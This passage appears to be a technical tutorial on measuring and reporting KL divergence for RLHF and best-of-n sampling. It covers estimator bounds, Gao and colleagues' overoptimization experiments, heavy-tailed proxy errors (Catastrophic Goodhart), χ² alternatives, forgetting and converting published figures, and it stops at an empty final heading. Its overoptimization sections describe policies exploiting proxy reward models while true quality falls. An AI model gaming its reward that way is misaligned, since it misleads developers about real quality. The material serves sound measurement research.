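*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the KL penalty. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long reasoning can move far from its starting point. Readers have more reason to want the divergence measured here, since the method is expected to produce a large one.

*DAPO* removed the KL penalty and trained a 32-billion-parameter model to a score of 50 on a competition mathematics test, compared with 30 for ordinary GRPO. The paper's breakdown of the gain covers five other changes, so the gain is not evidence that removing the penalty helped. Results elsewhere are mixed. On a test of predicting the inputs and outputs of code, Shah and colleagues got the best performance with no KL term. When older versions of the policy generated the training data, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized runs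 that were unstable without a penalty. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, adding K3 to the loss improved a 4-billion-parameter model on all six mathematics benchmarks and made a 30-billion-parameter model worse on all six.

*DAPO* keeps a limit called clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond 1.28 times its value under the policy that generated the batch. Clipping is not a KL budget, because the limit resets with each batch. Ten successive increases of 28 percent would make a token almost 12 times as probable.

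Some software makes the distance harder to measure after training. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* says that with β at its default of 0, the program saves memory by not loading a reference model. The developer must therefore keep the starting checkpoint and measure the distance from it after training, which uses no extra memory during the run.

A report can then list the penalty and the distance separately. The figures here are invented:

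| Item | Run with a penalty | Run without one |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | K3 in the loss, per token; β = 0.04; rewards divided by each group's standard deviation | none |
| Reference | supervised checkpoint, fixed | supervised checkpoint, used only for measurement |
| Measured reverse KL | 12 nats per response | 31 nats per response |

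## Calculating the budget for best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling improves a model's answers without changing its weights. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The returned responses follow a different distribution from the reference policy's, so best-of-n is itself a policy, with a KL divergence from the reference.

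The usual estimators need each response's probability under the new policy. For best-of-n, that probability depends on how many of the reference policy's possible responses would score lower, which no model reports. Authors therefore usually calculate the divergence from n alone:

KL(πₙ ‖ ρ) = log n − (n − 1)/n

where πₙ is the best-of-n policy and ρ is the reference.

### Deriving the formula

A response's rank is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If no two responses have the same score, and each response is so improbable that it is almost never sampled twice, then the rank of a response sampled from that policy is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

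1. Drawing n responses gives n uniform ranks, and best-of-n returns the response with the highest. The chance that all n ranks are at most v is v^n.
2. The highest rank therefore has density n · v^(n−1), while a single draw from the reference has density 1 at every rank.
3. The log-ratio at rank v is log n + (n − 1) · log v.
4. The average of log v under the best-of-n density is −1/n, so the average log-ratio is log n − (n − 1)/n.

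Averaging over the reference's ranks instead gives the forward KL, which Mroueh lists as n − 1 − log n.

| n | Reverse KL (nats per response) | Forward KL (nats per response) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 59,988 |

The forward KL is so large because best-of-n almost never returns a low-ranked response. With n = 16, it returns a response from the bottom half once in 65,536 tries on average.

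When n is large, each doubling adds only about 0.69 nats to the reverse KL, so reaching a large divergence takes a lot of compute. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2024) stopped at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of compute on A100 GPUs.

The formula gives the same figure for every prompt, response length and reward model, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) presents it as exact if no single response has a positive probability (the distribution has "no point masses"). No language model strictly meets that condition, because every response it can produce has a positive probability. Several later papers used the formula without stating the condition.

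### Why the formula is an upper bound

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the true KL divergence. If responses are ordered from lowest to highest reward on a scale from 0 to 1, each response takes up an interval as wide as its probability under the reference model. Best-of-n returns a response whose interval runs from a to b with probability b^n − a^n.

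The best-of-n density rises across each interval, and the formula counts that rise as divergence. But every point in the interval stands for the same text, so the rise makes no difference to what the policy writes. The formula therefore exceeds the true divergence by

Σ πₙ(y) · (KL divergence of the best-of-n density from a uniform one, within the interval of y)

No term in this sum is negative, so the true divergence cannot exceed the formula for any prompt, or on average over prompts.

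Beirami and colleagues assumed a finite set of responses with no tied rewards. Mroueh extended the bound to infinite sets and tied rewards, and proved that it is exact when each response has a different reward and the rewards vary continuously. Some newer papers, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, use the formula as an upper bound.

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the failure with two equally likely outcomes that have different rewards, as in the earlier case where "yes" has a reward of 1 and "no" has a reward of 0. Best-of-n returns "no" only if all n draws are "no", which has probability 1/2^n. The last column gives their replacement estimator, explained below.

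| n | Probability of "no" | True KL (nats) | Formula | Replacement estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.131 | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.459 | 0.636 | 0.499 |
| 16 | 0.000015 | 0.693 | 1.835 | 0.693 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.693 | 5.909 | 0.693 |

In this case, the true divergence stays below its limit of log 2, or 0.693 nats, however large n is. At n = 60,000, the formula gives more than 14 times that limit.

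### When the gap is small and when it grows

Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1) · δ, where δ is the probability the reference policy assigns to its most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the gap at n = 16 is at most 0.0005 nats.

This guarantee is conservative. For a reference policy with 10,000 equally likely responses and n = 1,000, it allows a gap of 200 nats, but the actual gap is about 0.0004 nats. When all responses are equally likely, the formula stays accurate until n approaches the number of possible responses.

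The gap between the formula log n − (n−1)/n and the true KL divergence grows without limit as n becomes large compared with 1/ε, where ε is the reference policy's probability of the highest-scoring response. Best-of-n raises that response's probability by a larger factor than any other's, and that factor is at most 1/ε because a probability can't exceed 1. The true divergence therefore can't exceed log(1/ε), while the formula keeps rising with log n. For example, if a model answers a factual question with the same word 90 percent of the time and the reward model prefers that answer, the divergence can't exceed 0.105 nats, but the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16.

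Beirami and colleagues tested four hand-picked prompts with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For prompts with predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was already much too high when n was about 20. They used the model's own probability of a response as the reward, so the most likely response was also the best one. This favors a large gap between the formula and the true value, although they saw similar trends when they rewarded short responses.

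Tied rewards can cause the same failure even if the model never repeats itself. Suppose a program scores math solutions as right or wrong, the reference policy is right half the time, and every solution is a different long text. If the software returns the first correct solution it drew, selection changes only the share of correct solutions, so the true divergence is the same as in the table, with a limit of 0.693 nats. If it returns the shortest correct solution instead, selection also changes which correct solutions appear, and the divergence at n = 16 can approach 1.84 nats.

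### The replacement estimator

Beirami and colleagues' estimator uses the reference policy's probability of the response that best-of-n selected:

1. Run best-of-n on a prompt and keep the selected response.
2. Add up its token log-probabilities under the reference, and take the exponential to get the probability ε of the whole response.
3. Calculate q = 1 − (1 − ε)^n.
4. Calculate d = (1 − q) · ( log n + (n − 1) · log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ) + q · log(q/ε).
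5. Repeat and average d over runs and prompts.

The calculation treats the selected response as the best possible one, occupying an interval of width ε at the top of the scale. It counts that interval as a single response and applies the reasoning behind the formula to everything below it. For a long response, ε may be so small that the computer rounds 1 − ε to 1 and step 4 fails. In that case, the formula gives practically the correct value.

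Beirami and colleagues prove that d is never negative and never exceeds the formula, and that d is an upper bound on the true divergence if ε is the probability of the best possible response. In practice, nobody knows whether the selected response is the best possible. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average of d over selected responses is also an upper bound. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases, but they have no proof.

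The estimates can vary widely between runs. In one test case, the best of five possible responses has a probability of 0.0001 and the other four are equally likely. With n = 1,000, about 10 percent of runs draw the best response and give an estimate of 5.91 nats, while the rest give 1.39. The average is 1.82, which matches the true divergence to two decimal places. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.1 nats would take about 180 runs, or 180,000 draws.

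The evidence from real models is weaker. For the Gemma prompts, Beirami and colleagues compared the estimator with their proven upper bound, using 100 samples to estimate the probability of the best response. Both calculations use the same function d, so their close agreement is only weak evidence that either is close to the true value.

The estimator also doesn't correct for ties. In the mathematics example, each solution has a tiny probability, so d stays close to 1.84 at n = 16 although the true divergence is 0.693. For right-or-wrong rewards with ties going to the first response drawn, a direct calculation is better. If p is the reference policy's share of correct responses and s = 1 − (1 − p)^n, the divergence is

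s · log(s/p) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − p))

The share p differs between prompts, so an author should calculate this for each prompt and then average.

### Best-of-n and RL on the same plot

Papers often plot reward against KL for best-of-n and RL on the same graph. The best-of-n KL values usually come from the formula and the RL values from sampled log-ratios, so the horizontal axis shows an upper bound for best-of-n and an estimate for RL.

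In the two-response case, best-of-16 already returns "yes" almost every time. As n rises to 60,000, the formula moves the plotted point from 1.84 to 10 nats with no gain in reward. A reader would see a long plateau and conclude that extra divergence had stopped helping, although the policy had hardly changed. An RL policy that always returns "yes" would appear at 0.693 nats, so it would seem to get the same reward with a fourteenth of the divergence, even though the two policies are almost identical.

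This error most affects yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice tests, short factual answers and tasks with right-or-wrong rewards. It is usually negligible for long, varied responses with finely graded scores.

The error always overstates the KL of best-of-n, shifting its curve to the right, so Beirami and colleagues call published reward–KL curves based on the formula conservative. Correcting the error can only strengthen a finding that best-of-n gets more reward than RL at equal KL, but it could reverse the opposite finding. Even with correct KL values, the best-of-n and RL curves can have different shapes, as Gao and colleagues found.

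The RL values can also have errors. Coste and colleagues used the formula for best-of-n but the biased K2 estimator for PPO, and warn in a figure caption that the two KL scales differ. They also list a top-p of 0.9 for generating answers and 1.0 for PPO training. If they sampled the best-of-n answers with a top-p of 0.9, the formula measures the distance from the truncated sampler and leaves out the distance between that sampler and the full model.

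### Variants with different formulas

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(reward/β). As n grows, its distribution approaches the optimum of the usual KL-penalized objective with the same β. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) bounds its KL divergence by log( n / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−R/β)) ) for rewards between 0 and R. For ordinary best-of-n, this bound becomes log n, which is looser than the standard formula.

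*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives an upper bound on the divergence that also depends on how the rewards are distributed. The bound is the average, over many sets of candidates, of Σ λ · log(nλ), where λ is a candidate's selection probability and the sum runs over the candidates in a set. It exceeds its large-n limit by less than log 2. In the two-response case with β = 0.455 and n = 4, the true divergence is 0.235 nats, while this bound is 0.319 and the bound of Aminian and colleagues is 1.099.

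Blockwise best-of-n selects a candidate after every block of tokens. Beirami and colleagues show that its KL divergence is at most the formula's value times the average number of blocks. Choosing the best of 16 candidates for each of eight blocks could therefore use up to 14.7 nats, compared with 1.84 for a single selection at the end.

Another method draws responses from the reference policy until one reaches a set reward. Its KL divergence from that policy is exactly log(1/w), where w is the share of the reference policy's responses that reach the set reward. If a fifth of them do, the divergence is 1.61 nats.

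### Models trained on the selected responses

Some developers train a model to imitate best-of-n, so that it needs only one sample per answer. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) does this in repeated rounds, each imitating the best-of-n version of a recent copy of the model. The trained model may not reproduce the best-of-n distribution exactly, so the formula no longer gives its divergence or even a guaranteed upper bound. An author should measure the trained model's divergence from samples, as for any other fine-tuned policy.

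Repeated rounds of best-of-n also compound. Sessa and colleagues note that applying best-of-n to a best-of-n policy is equivalent to applying best-of-n² to the original. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would therefore match best-of-1,024, for which the formula gives 5.93 nats. Summing the formula's values for each round would give only 1.93 nats.

### What to report

A paper that reports a best-of-n result should give n, so that readers can recalculate the KL figure, and identify the exact reward model, because the true divergence depends on which responses that model ranks highest. It should also give the rule for breaking ties, which matters most when rewards take only a few values. Finally, it should name the reference checkpoint and its sampling settings, and state whether the KL figure is an upper bound or an estimate and whether any model was later trained on the selected responses.

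An entry might read: "We used best-of-16 sampling from the supervised checkpoint at temperature 1, without truncation. We ranked responses with reward model A, version 2, and broke ties in favor of the first response drawn. The formula gives a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats per response. We did no later training on the selected responses."

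## Choosing a measure of optimization when methods differ

Even if a best-of-n policy and an RL policy are both 6 nats from the same reference, and the two measurements match in every detail, this does not show that the two methods optimized equally hard against the reward model or changed the quality of the answers by the same amount. The evidence for separating these questions begins with the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues, the starting point for later work on overoptimization.

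### The 2022 experiments

Tracking how quality changes during optimization takes very many judgments, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these labels and used the smaller models' scores as proxy rewards. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO.

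With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. Single prompts are erratic like this, so the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

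Two formulas fitted these averages. With d = √KL and KL in nats, the gain in gold reward R is

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

RL: R = d · (α − β · log d)

α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = β · d. One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at the maximum. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails when d is very small.

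Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, to test a prediction they had made in advance.

RL used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to make it fall. KL rises slowly with n in best-of-n, but in RL without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although RL at first needed a larger proxy gain for the same gold gain and later reached a higher peak gold reward.

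Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in RL. At a given KL, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the training early would. It did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, so measured by proxy reward, a penalized run would seem more heavily optimized than an unpenalized run with the same KL and gold reward. They caution that this result may depend strongly on their training settings.

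### Converting the fitted coefficients

The coefficients depend on the unit of KL. Switching from nats to bits makes d 1.201 times as large, so for the same best-of-n curve it multiplies α by 0.833 and β by 0.693. The values of α and β in nats below are invented:

| Best-of-n curve | KL in nats | KL in bits |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 0.833 |
| β | 0.2 | 0.139 |
| √KL at the peak | 2.5 | 3.00 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 | 9.02 |
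| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A reader who assumed the coefficients in the last column were in nats would put the peak at 9.02 nats, which is 44 percent too high. The RL formula needs a different conversion because d also appears inside the logarithm. Its β becomes 0.833 · β, and its α becomes 0.833 · (α + 0.183 · β). Authors who publish fitted coefficients should state the unit of KL and the scale of the reward.

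### Large divergences that do little, and small ones that do a lot

Suppose the reference policy answers "yes" and "no" equally often and begins half its responses with "Well", independently of the answer. One fine-tuned policy always answers "yes" but still begins half its responses with "Well". Another always begins with "Well" but still answers "yes" half the time, independently of the opening. Both have a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.693 nats, from the reference. If "yes" receives a reward of 1 and "no" receives 0, the first policy increases the average reward by 0.5 and the second leaves it unchanged.

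Small divergences can be just as misleading. If training raises the probability of a response from one in a million to one in a thousand and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged, the reverse KL is only 0.006 nats. A service that answers a million requests a day would go from giving that response about once a day to about a thousand times a day.

A few tokens can also decide the outcome of a long response. *Sparse but Critical* swapped tokens between the original Qwen2.5-32B model and an RL-trained version of it. Using about 38 of the trained model's tokens per answer, under 4 percent, raised the original model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 8 to over 25 percent, matching the trained model. Using 29 of the original model's tokens per answer lowered the trained model's accuracy to about 8 percent. Supervised fine-tuning of the same original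 model changed the distributions at many more positions. Two policies could therefore have the same total KL even if training changed a few decisive choices in one and slightly reworded everything in the other.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that KL can fail completely as a safeguard if errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL, with true quality no better than the reference's. For example, suppose the proxy reward of the reference's responses exceeds any level t above 1 with probability 1/t². The policy makes responses above some very high level more common and otherwise copies the reference:

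| Reward level | Reference's chance of exceeding it | Policy's chance | Gain in average proxy reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |

The gain stays the same while the KL falls by a factor of 70. When errors and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty instead lets true quality grow without limit.

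The two public reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed, so this failure may be rare with present reward models. But they doubt that the errors are independent of quality, and later sources of reward could have heavier tails. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found was so improbable under a Llama chat model that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL, a policy could sample only from the best one in 630,000 of the reference model's responses.

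### χ² divergence as an alternative

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose limiting the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead. For whole responses it is

χ²(π ‖ ρ) = E( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) − 1

averaged over the trained policy's responses. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a response that becomes a million times more probable counts for far more in χ². In both rows of the heavy-tailed example, χ² is about 100, so a limit of 10 would rule out both policies.

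The proposal comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1, and χ² is 1, then the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

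The measured advantage of χ² over KL for language models is small so far. With the best penalty strength for each divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues report a median true reward of 16.94 for χ² and 16.81 for KL over five random seeds. The standard deviations were 0.07 and 0.27, so the gap is within the spread of the KL runs. Both medians are above the starting policy's score of 16.37, whereas training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16.

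In tasks where an agent acts many times in a changing environment, their results more clearly favor a different change, which is to penalize differences from the starting policy in how often the agent reaches each situation, instead of in its choice of action at each step. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the usual KL penalty on actions gave no improvement over the starting policy, while a χ² penalty on situations and actions together reduced the loss by about a third. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response per prompt.

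χ² is impractical to report for long responses. If the log-ratios are normally distributed and the KL is 10 nats, χ² is about 485 million, and most of it comes from responses too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary size. For best-of-n, the reasoning behind the KL formula gives χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 7.3 at n = 16 and 499 at n = 1,000.

### How well KL trends transfer

KL works best within a single method. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, and for RL a single value of α fitted every size, so they could predict the peak gold reward for different proxies. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters also reached their peaks at almost the same KL.

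That last pattern did not hold in a later test. *Maximum entropy* RL rewards a policy for keeping its outputs varied and uses no reference model in its objective. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, at similar KL values, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse. The earlier finding rests on only two policy sizes, so a KL that was safe for one model is weak evidence that the same KL is safe for another. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines at higher KL budgets for direct alignment algorithms, which have no separate reward model.

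The amount of preference data matters as well. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, but they found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain is at most

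σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the KL ceiling, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, a larger KL budget cannot raise this limit. If p is 0.01, that happens at 5.3 nats with 10,000 comparisons and at 9.9 nats with a million.

The formula's dependence on data was tested with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation, both for best-of-n and for direct reweighting of the reference model's responses. Because p is hard to measure, the formula is more useful for deciding how much to raise a budget when data grows than for setting the initial budget. Under the formula, two laboratories with the same KL ceiling can face different risks of overoptimization if one has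 a hundred times as much preference data.

True reward often rises and then falls as optimization increases, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. This proxy still ranks outputs correctly despite its wrong scores, so best-of-n never makes quality fall. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, true reward can rise throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. An author who has measured only the rising part of a curve therefore can't assume that it will peak, or calculate where.

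### KL as a predictor of forgetting

KL is also worth reporting because it may predict the loss of old skills. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit and clothing experiment, forward KL on the new task was the best predictor of forgetting. Total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability) explained 80 percent of the differences in forgetting, and changes in the network's internal activations explained 52 to 55 percent.

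They also tested the relationship by intervening on the digit task. They calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest in KL to its starting point, then used those labels for supervised training. The resulting network forgot less than one trained with RL. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because ordinary supervised training caused more forgetting than RL in the same experiment. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relationship between KL and forgetting in its theory.

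Results from language models are less consistent. *Retaining by Doing* reports a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and the average drop on other tasks. For each model and training task, RL had the smallest KL and the smallest drop. But a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with RL on an arithmetic game had a KL of 70.6 and no drop, while supervised training on instructions gave the same model a KL of 61.1 and a drop of 26.2 points. KL ranged from 35 to 1,255 on the arithmetic game and from 1.5 to 61 on instructions, so the overall correlation mixes tasks with very different KL scales.

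*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship between KL per token and forgetting in models that were learning new facts. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, depending on the model, the training data and the skill tested. Each correlation used only six points, so it would need to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to reach the usual 5 percent significance level. These results do not confirm the relationship, but they are too imprecise to refute it.

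Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the problem lies in which prompts are used to measure KL. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most B · √(KL/2), where B is the range of possible rewards and KL is the forward KL per response from the model before the new training to the model after it, measured on the old task's prompts. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a KL of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, the limit is 100 points, which is already the largest possible loss, so the bound is of no use to a developer.

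Low KL on the new task's prompts does not guarantee that a model has kept its skill at an old task, unless the two tasks are similar. Luo and colleagues experimented with models that handle images and text, and found that GRPO's usual KL penalty did not reduce forgetting and made the models learn the new task less well. A developer who has prompts from the old task should therefore measure KL on those and also test the old skill directly. Without such prompts, new-task KL is best used only to compare runs of the same model on the same task.

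### Other measures to report beside KL

Several simpler measures can fill some of the gaps that KL leaves when methods differ.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward gain | how far the method raised the score it was optimizing | true quality, and changes that do not affect the score |
| Win rate | how often a judge prefers the new responses | differences between policies that both win almost every time |
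| Training steps | progress within one run | batch size, learning rate and steps that teach the model nothing |
| Number of samples | how widely the method searched | how much the policy changed in response to each sample |
| Compute | what the optimization cost | whether the cost produced any change |
| Distance between weights | change in the stored model | the effect on responses |

**Proxy reward gain** is the best measure to report alongside KL when comparing best-of-n with RL on the same reward model. Raw gains from different reward models are not comparable, because each model has its own scale. Dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the reference policy's proxy rewards helps. If those rewards are normally distributed, best-of-16 gains about 1.77 standard deviations and best-of-1,000 about 3.24. An author can then describe an RL policy by the value of n that gives the same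 proxy gain. This matching fails with right-or-wrong rewards, where every method stops at the same maximum.

**Win rate** is easy to understand, but it saturates. If the reward model that selects the sample also judges the comparison, and scores never tie, best-of-n beats a single draw from the reference with probability n/(n + 1). From n = 16 to n = 1,000, this win rate rises only from 94 to 99.9 percent, while the KL formula rises from 1.84 to 5.91 nats. A win rate from an independent judge is evidence about quality rather than the amount of optimization, and its reliability depends on the judge.

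Elo ratings, which convert pairwise comparisons into a score for each competitor, avoid the 100 percent ceiling but still depend on the judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of language-model judges and rated the results with a larger gold judge. With one specially trained 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the untrained version of that judge had a lower peak but was at 542 by that step. The ranking therefore depends on whether peaks or final models are compared. Each judge's ratings also form a separate scale, so a rating of 800 from the training judge does not mean the same quality as 800 from the gold judge.

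The number of **training steps** can greatly overstate how much a model was optimized. In one run in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the reward checked only whether the model's final decision was right. The model soon got every decision in a group right, so GRPO-style training had no reward differences to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. When the reward instead checked the model's reasons exactly, 150 steps raised the score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

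The two methods use **samples and compute** at different times. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses for every prompt, while RL generates its samples during training and then needs only one response per prompt. If RL training uses a million responses, best-of-16 generates as many extra responses after about 67,000 prompts. This count excludes the compute used to score responses and update the model's weights, so a full comparison also needs hardware hours and the expected number of prompts.

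**Distance between weights** is always zero for best-of-n, which changes no weights. Even between fine-tuned models, it is a poor guide to behavior, since Shenfeld and colleagues saw large weight changes without forgetting and forgetting after small weight changes. Counting the changed weights can be worse, since they found that RL appeared to change few weights only because the BF16 format rounded small updates away. The same training in 32-bit numbers gave identical performance, but the updates were no longer sparse.

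An author comparing best-of-n with RL can plot an independent measure of quality twice, once against KL and once against proxy reward gain. If one method is ahead on both plots, the conclusion doesn't depend on which measure of optimization is used. If the plots disagree, the KL plot is appropriate for questions about how far the model has moved from its reference, and the reward plot for questions about how strongly each method has optimized against the reward model.

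## Reading and converting published figures

A reader comparing KL figures from two papers has only the published information. They can remove some differences between the figures with arithmetic alone. Removing others also requires one more number, such as the average response length, and removing the rest requires the models themselves.

### Five checks before comparing

1. Make sure that both figures are measured distances, not ceilings or penalty coefficients.
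2. Write out each divergence in full, with the order of the two models, the model that generated the text, the reference checkpoint, the prompts and the sampling settings. If any of these differ, the figures measure different quantities, and no change of unit will reconcile them.
3. Convert both figures to nats per response.
4. Find out how the authors got each number, since a biased estimator or an upper bound can be far from the true divergence.
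5. Compare the remaining gap with the sampling error of the two figures.

The word "budget" is a common reason for failing the first check. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits how far a model's output can move from a reference distribution during generation. It sets a ceiling of K for a response of up to T tokens, which gives a base rate of K/T per token, and it carries unused budget over to later tokens. If K is 20 nats and T is 200, the base rate is 0.1 nats per token. That figure comes from the ceiling, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measured average. A model that used only 0.04 nats per token over 200 tokens would have a measured divergence of 8 nats under the same 20-nat ceiling.

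*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses "training KL budget" to mean the divergence that results from a particular β. The researchers chose β to preserve the helpfulness reward and keep the policy's entropy roughly constant. The divergence passes the first check, but β does not.

If a paper gives both a penalty coefficient and a measured KL, their product is the size of the penalty in units of reward. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and reported that KL was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. On their reward scale, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another has a 52.5 percent chance of being preferred. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

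### Exact conversions

| Published figure | Conversion to nats per response |
|---|---|
| bits per response | multiply by 0.693 |
| square root of the average KL in nats | square it |
| square root of the average KL in bits | square it, then multiply by 0.693 |
| n, for best-of-n | log n − (n − 1)/n, which is an upper bound |

These conversions require the unit, which a reader can sometimes work out from the mathematics. Amini and colleagues do not name a unit where they report their divergence of 6.76, but they explain that K3 is never negative because log r is at most r − 1. That inequality fails at r = 1.5 with base-2 logarithms, so they must be using natural logarithms. The divergence is therefore 6.76 nats, or 9.75 bits, and the square root of the value in nats is 2.6.

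Values read off the graphs in Gao et al. and Coste et al. need more care because both papers use square-root axes. The point halfway between 0 and 100 on such an axis is 25, and the point halfway between 25 and 100 is about 56. If the labels are square roots, the reading has to be squared, which roughly doubles any percentage error. For example, reading 5.1 instead of 5 gives 26 nats instead of 25.

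Rounding limits how precisely n can be recovered from a published KL figure. Coste and colleagues give a maximum of about 8.4 nats for best-of-n, which matches any n between about 11,500 and 12,700. They also report n = 12,500, which is more useful.

### Conversions that need more data

Multiplying a pooled per-token mean by the average response length gives the per-sequence mean (0.028 × 500 = 14 nats in the earlier example). This conversion doesn't work for a mean of per-response averages, which would give 0.06 × 500 = 30 nats instead of 14 in the same example.

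To convert KL per token to KL per response, the per-token figure must be multiplied by the average length of the same responses. Some papers give only the maximum length, which yields an upper limit. Shah and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens, so a pooled mean of 0.01 nats per token on their responses would be at most 10.2 nats per response.

If an author averaged square roots instead of taking the root of the average, the missing number is the spread of the roots:

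average KL = (average root)² + variance of the roots

For the earlier prompts with divergences of 1 and 25 nats, this gives 3² + 4 = 13 nats.

A reader can sometimes recover the average for one type of prompt from an average over mixed prompts. The earlier test set had equal numbers of news articles and arithmetic questions, with averages of 5.5 nats overall and 1 nat on arithmetic, so the average on news was 2 × 5.5 − 1 = 10 nats. When the numbers are unequal, each type's average is weighted by its share of the prompts. Bai and colleagues trained on 137,000 prompts from their human-feedback dataset and 369,000 written by a language model, so an average over all of them would give the model-written prompts a weight of 73 percent.

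### Conversions that need the models

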